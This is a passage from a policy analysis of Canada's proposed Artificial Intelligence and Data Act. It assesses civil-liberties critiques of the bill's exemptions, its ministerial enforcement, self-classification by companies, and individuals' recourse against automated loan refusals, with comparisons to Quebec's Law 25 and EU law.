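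By April 2024 the CCLA wanted the government to withdraw AIDA, which it called "a disaster for privacy and human rights" in its current form (CCLA, 2024). The joint letter of 24 April cited the "exceptionally broad scope" of the November amendments as proof of the bill's flaws. The amendments are good evidence against the bill as tabled, since a department does not normally rewrite most of a sound law, but they are poor evidence against the amended version. Critics had spent a year asking for changes, and if large changes prove that a bill deserves withdrawal, no minister could save a bad bill by amending it.

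The letter's argument about consultation is better. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group and its co-signatories noted that both the Assembly of First Nations and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce had called for more consultation before AIDA passed. The Assembly objected that Canada had not consulted First Nations on a nation-to-nation basis. The co-signatories added that Champagne's further letter, in March 2024, gave no sign that he had done so before introducing the bill. Improving the list of high-impact uses could not make up for that lack of consultation.

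### Police, courts and security agencies

The amendments left AIDA's exclusion of federal government institutions unchanged. Although courts and police are mostly public bodies, Classes 6 and 7 would have regulated the companies that supply them. ISED said that AIDA would apply to a high-impact system made available in interprovincial or international trade "for use by police, courts, or healthcare authorities". It argued that governments already answer to the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and that the Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments.

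That reply answers part of the criticism. A company selling facial recognition software to a police force would have had to assess the software's impacts, test its safeguards and supply a manual. But whoever managed the system's operations would have had to monitor it in use, publish a description of its use and report serious incidents. If the police ran the software themselves, AIDA would not have imposed those duties on them. Andrey called this a "double standard" at the November hearing. The Charter binds the police, but it mostly helps people who know the police have used a system on them, and a public description is one way they might find out.

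Section 3(2) gave security agencies a wider exemption by also excluding private companies' products under the agencies' direction or control. Konikoff called such exclusions dangerous because these bodies often do their public work with AI acquired from private companies. McSorley said the clause would create a "human rights and civil liberties black hole" and asked what would happen if a tool built for an agency leaked or its maker sold it abroad.

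The Right2YourFace letter said that technology developed for these agencies was exempt, which slightly overstated the bill's text. The exemption depended on direction or control, so AIDA might still have covered an ordinary commercial product that an agency bought, as long as its maker controlled it. But the bill did not define what counted as control, and a company with a security contract would have had an incentive to read the exemption broadly.

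Balsillie and colleagues proposed rewriting section 3(2) so that AIDA applied to commercially acquired products under these agencies' control, and adding an eighth class for AI that assists the intelligence agencies and the armed forces. The minister's amendments included neither change. They also kept cabinet's power to extend the exemption by regulation to other federal or provincial agencies. Cabinet could therefore have exempted products under the control of a police service, even with class 7 still in the schedule.

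## Enforcement inside the industry department and recourse for individuals

The minister enforcing AIDA, by default the minister of industry, could have named an ISED official as AI and Data Commissioner but would not have had to. A commissioner would have had only the powers the minister chose to delegate.

The Privacy Commissioner, who oversees the private-sector privacy law, is far more independent than the AIDA commissioner would have been. Charland and colleagues note that Philippe Dufresne began a seven-year term as Privacy Commissioner in 2022, and that the CPPA required the commissioner to report every year to both houses of Parliament. AIDA gave its commissioner no fixed term and no link to Parliament. Tim McSorley told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 2 November 2023 that the AIDA commissioner would have "no independence to enforce the provisions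 of AIDA".

### One department with several roles

Konikoff and colleagues objected that the ministry that drafted the law would also write its regulations and enforce both. They called this "a blurred line between parliamentary action and executive decision-making". In its petition, which they attached to the submission, the CCLA added that the same minister was responsible for promoting AI innovation.

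The petition's point is the more serious one. Canadian departments routinely draft bills and regulations, and some also enforce the rules they write, as Health Canada does for medicines. But a minister who had spent a year persuading an AI company to open a laboratory in Montreal might later have had to decide whether to order its product off the market. The government closely linked regulating AI with attracting investment. In a November 2023 letter, Champagne warned that if Parliament did not act, Canada "would not be an attractive location for investors".

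The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear reactors until Congress split it up in the mid-1970s, after years of complaints that it was too close to the industry. That history supports the CCLA's criticism, but a regulator doesn't necessarily have to be outside the department. The Competition Bureau is also part of ISED, yet cabinet appoints its commissioner, who has to take contested cases to a separate tribunal. How officials are appointed and removed, and who makes the final decision, probably matter more than which department they work in.

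At the November hearing, Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia wanted the commissioner to report to Parliament, because a ministry that sponsors AI "will have a strong temptation to look the other way". Brian Masse, a New Democratic member, suggested an independent officer of Parliament. Hatfield and Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada liked the idea, though Polsky insisted on full funding and wanted the office to test AI products before companies could sell them. Sam Andrey of The Dais preferred a parliamentary appointment but would have accepted a cabinet appointment as an imperfect minimum.

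The CCLA's position softened over the summer of 2023. Its July petition asked the government to move oversight of AIDA to the Privacy Commissioner and give that office more money. By September, recommendation 17 asked either for an independent regulator or for the minister to share oversight of ministerial orders with the Privacy Commissioner. It did not explain what sharing meant, and a duty to consult the commissioner would be much weaker than a veto. The shared oversight would also have covered only the orders, so the minister and cabinet would still have written the regulations.

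Andrey saw arguments for and against giving enforcement to the Privacy Commissioner, since the risks of AI go beyond privacy. A triage system could send the wrong patient home without mishandling anyone's data. Still, Bill C-27 itself provided a good argument for independence, which the CCLA did not use. The CPPA would have let the Privacy Commissioner order companies to stop breaking the privacy rules. The government was therefore willing to let an independent officer issue binding orders about data, but it kept the equivalent orders about AI for a minister.

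### The commissioner's powers after the November amendments

ISED acknowledged in its guide to the amendments that many stakeholders thought AIDA gave the minister too much power, and that some saw a conflict of interest. Its answer was to write the commissioner's powers into the act. The commissioner could:

- order a company to hand over its accountability framework (a written account of who is responsible for a system and how they manage its risks) and recommend changes to it (section 13);
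- demand a company's assessment of whether its system was high-impact, and tell the company in writing, with reasons, whether the commissioner agreed (section 14);
- audit a company on reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the rules or was likely to (section 15);
- refuse a minister's request for an audit, with written reasons, if those grounds were missing (section 15.1).

The amendments improved the audit power. Under the tabled bill, the minister could only order a company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor. The amended section 15 let the commissioner's staff enter business premises, copy data and test the system themselves. Andrey had asked for audits without prior suspicion. The amendments did not allow these, but sections 13 and 14 at least let the commissioner demand documents without grounds.

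Section 15.1 protected companies from a minister who wanted to harass them, but the amendments did little to address the CCLA's worry that a minister might leave a favoured company alone. They set no fixed term for the commissioner and no limits on dismissal. If the minister named no commissioner, the minister would exercise all of the commissioner's powers.

The minister also kept the power to order a company to fix a problem or withdraw a system. Suppose the commissioner audited a lender and found that its software discriminated against women. The minister could have declined to act without giving reasons, although the commissioner would have had to give reasons for refusing the minister. The commissioner could have passed the evidence to another regulator, such as the Privacy Commissioner, and would have published an annual report. Those safeguards are useful, but they don't address recommendation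 17, which was about the orders. ISED acknowledged that the commissioner "would still sit within ISED".

### Companies that classify their own systems

Section 7 of the tabled bill required each company to assess whether its own system was high-impact. Konikoff and colleagues feared that companies would use high-impact systems "without identifying them as such". Companies had a clear incentive to do so, since one that answered "no" would escape most of the act. The minister could check an assessment by demanding the company's record of its reasons.

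Section 14 strengthened the check in one way by having an official give a second opinion. The opinion would not have bound the company by itself, but ignoring it would have given the commissioner reasonable grounds for an audit, and the minister could then have ordered the company to comply.

The amendments also removed the general duty to assess a system and the duty to record the reasons, as Austin and colleagues' comparison of the two texts shows. A company that thought its product fell outside the schedule might have had nothing on file until the commissioner asked. With no public register of AI systems, the commissioner would also have had to work out which companies to ask. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, handles this better because a provider that considers a system on the high-risk list to be exempt must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register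 the system. The authorities can overrule the provider.

Recommendation 18 would have gone further by having an independent third party classify systems, which seems excessive. Section 7 applied to every AI system the act covered, so the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner would have needed an outside assessor to confirm that its product was harmless. Andrey told the committee that AI auditing was not yet an established practice, and that it was unclear whether computer scientists, accountants or lawyers should do it. If companies chose and paid the assessors, the conflict of interest would partly return. The European law, which the CCLA presented as a model, also leaves the first judgement to the provider.

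Under the government's amended section 7, a qualified third party would have had to assess whether the developer of a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, had met its duties before the system was released. Section 10 had no equivalent requirement for high-impact systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

### When software refuses a loan

Suppose an online lender's software turns down a loan application. Under the amended AIDA, the software would have been high-impact because it decides whether to provide a service to an individual. The lender would have had to manage the risk of bias and publish a description of the system, but the applicant could not have enforced either duty. AIDA contained no procedure for individual complaints. The amendments would have required lenders to let "users" give feedback on the system's performance, but the users of lending software are arguably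 the lender's staff.

The applicant would have done better under the CPPA, which gave people a right to an explanation when an automated system made a prediction, recommendation or decision that could significantly affect them. The applicant would write to the lender, which had 30 days to reply and could take up to 30 more. The lender had to identify the type of personal information it used, its source, and the main factors behind the refusal.

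If the main factor in the decision was an unpaid debt that belonged to somebody else, the applicant could make the lender correct its records. If the debt was the applicant's own, run up during a few months out of work, the applicant might want to explain this to a person, but the CPPA gave no explicit right to do so. In both cases the lender could have left its decision unchanged.

At the November hearing, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, a Bloc Québécois member, asked Konikoff about this gap. Konikoff pointed to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated systems. He thought it could serve as a template for AIDA. He agreed that Bill C-27 should include provisions like those in Europe and in Law 25, Quebec's 2021 privacy reform. Savard-Tremblay then asked whether there was any body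 where consumers could contest an automated decision. "No. I don't think so," Konikoff replied. Andrey added that people could request information but could not appeal the decision or have a human review it.

Konikoff was right that nobody could have overturned the refusal merely because it was a poor decision, but he understated the applicant's options. The applicant could have complained to the Privacy Commissioner if the lender withheld the explanation, relied on inaccurate information or used personal information in a way a reasonable person would find inappropriate. The commissioner could have ordered the lender to comply and, for breaches of certain provisions, recommended a penalty. The CPPA would also have let people sue for damages, but only after the commissioner or the tribunal had found a breach, or a court had fined the company for one.

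The applicant could also have complained under existing human rights law, to the Canadian Human Rights Commission if the lender was a bank and usually to a provincial body if it was not. A complaint can lead to compensation and an order to stop the practice, but it must involve a prohibited ground such as race, sex or disability, and the federal act does not list unemployment as one. An explanation that mentions the applicant's postal code might raise suspicion, but proving discrimination would probably require comparing many applications.

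AIDA's commissioner could have made that comparison by testing the system, but needed reasonable grounds to begin an audit. A complaints procedure would have helped the applicant and given the regulator an obvious source of such grounds, and Andrey criticised AIDA for lacking one. He also noted that AIDA did not protect whistle-blowers, although the CPPA, in the same bill, protected employees who reported privacy breaches.

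### Notice and opting out

An applicant who doesn't know that software made the decision is unlikely to ask for an explanation of it. Konikoff and colleagues similarly argued that people cannot complain about a process they don't understand or don't know is in use. They called for "meaningful notice" of algorithmic technologies and the ability to opt out of their use in decisions. Their examples were patients whose information goes into a diagnostic AI and artists whose work companies use to generate AI art.

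They were right about notice. The CPPA required only a general account of the lender's automated systems, which an applicant would have had to find. The amended AIDA's rule about systems that people might mistake for a human being would not have helped, because an applicant would not mistake an online form that returns a refusal for a person.

A right to opt out is more difficult. A lender that uses software to detect fraud could hardly let fraudsters decline the check. Honest applicants who opted out might wait weeks for a loan officer, who could also be biased. A right to human review after a refusal would give most people what they need and cost less, since only those who objected would use it.

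The submission's recommendations were also narrower than its argument. Recommendation 19 was for transparency about all AI systems, including explanations of their decisions, training data and accuracy. None of the 23 recommendations included an opt-out, human review or a way for individuals to complain under AIDA. Konikoff went further in his November answers than in the submission he had co-written.

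### The privacy tribunal

Either side could have appealed the Privacy Commissioner's decision about the loan to the new Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal. The CCLA thought the tribunal lacked independence because cabinet would appoint its members on the minister's recommendation. Recommendation 10 would have ended the minister's role in appointments, required a judge's order before the tribunal could withhold a ruling as confidential, and allowed appeals to a court.

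The objection to the minister's role is reasonable, but Konikoff and colleagues made the tribunal sound worse than it was. They described its members as bureaucrats, but members would have served terms of up to five years, cabinet could have removed them only for cause, and at least three would have needed experience in information and privacy law. That was much more protection than AIDA gave its own commissioner. Konikoff and colleagues were right that nobody could appeal the tribunal's decisions, but they omitted that the Federal Court system could still review those decisions for legal errors.

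Delay was a bigger problem for individuals. John Lawford of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre estimated that the tribunal would add a year to a year and a half to a case, and said that people could not begin a class action until the tribunal had finished. Iqwinder Gaheer, a Liberal member, cited law professor Michael Geist's view that a properly constituted tribunal could be faster than the courts, and asked Konikoff how he would design one. Konikoff replied that his job was to point out the concerns.

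### The same refusal in Quebec and the EU

Quebec and the EU would give the applicant more than Bill C-27 offered, though with some limits that Konikoff did not mention.

| What the applicant wants | Bill C-27 | Quebec's Law 25 | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| To learn that software was involved | A general account of the lender's systems | Notice no later than the decision | Notice from the lender (AI Act) |
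| To get reasons | Yes, on request | Yes, on request | Yes, on request (AI Act) |
| To reach a human | No right | A chance to put their case to staff who can review the decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision (GDPR) |
| To complain to a public body | Privacy Commissioner, about privacy breaches only | Quebec's privacy regulator | Data protection authority (GDPR) or market surveillance authority (AI Act) |

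The GDPR lets a lender automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract or the applicant explicitly consents, as long as a human will review the case on request. It therefore gives applicants something closer to a right of review than the general right of refusal that Konikoff's description suggested. Its protections, like Quebec's, apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The CPPA's right to an explanation covered any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, so it would have applied even if a loan officer had approved the software's recommendation. Parliament would have needed to add human review without limiting it to fully automated decisions, as the GDPR does.

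The EU AI Act classifies software that assesses creditworthiness as high-risk, except when lenders use it to detect fraud. An applicant can ask the lender to explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The authority must take complaints into account but does not have to resolve the individual's case.

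The European Commission's original 2021 proposal included neither right. The European Parliament added both to its version in June 2023, three months before the CCLA filed its submission, so Konikoff and colleagues could have asked Canada to copy them. The lender's duty to notify applicants is among the high-risk duties that the EU has postponed to December 2027.
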